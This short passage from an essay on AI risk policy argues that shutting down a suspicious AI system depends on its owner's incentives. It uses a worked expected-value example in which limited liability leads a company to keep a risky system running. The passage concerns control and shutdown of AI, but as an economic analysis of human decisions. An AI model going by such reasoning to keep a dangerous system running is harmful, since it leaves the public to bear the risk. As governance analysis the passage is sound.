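These writers can add an account of who controls the off switch. Even if a machine depends on electricity, stopping it depends on its owner's willingness to do so. Suppose a company would lose $500 million by shutting down a suspicious system, and there is a 1% chance that the system will otherwise do $100 billion of damage to the public. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the public would want the company to shut it down. But if the company is worth $20 billion and can lose no more than that,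 its own expected loss from leaving the system on is only $200 million, so it would keep the system running if it considered only its own money.
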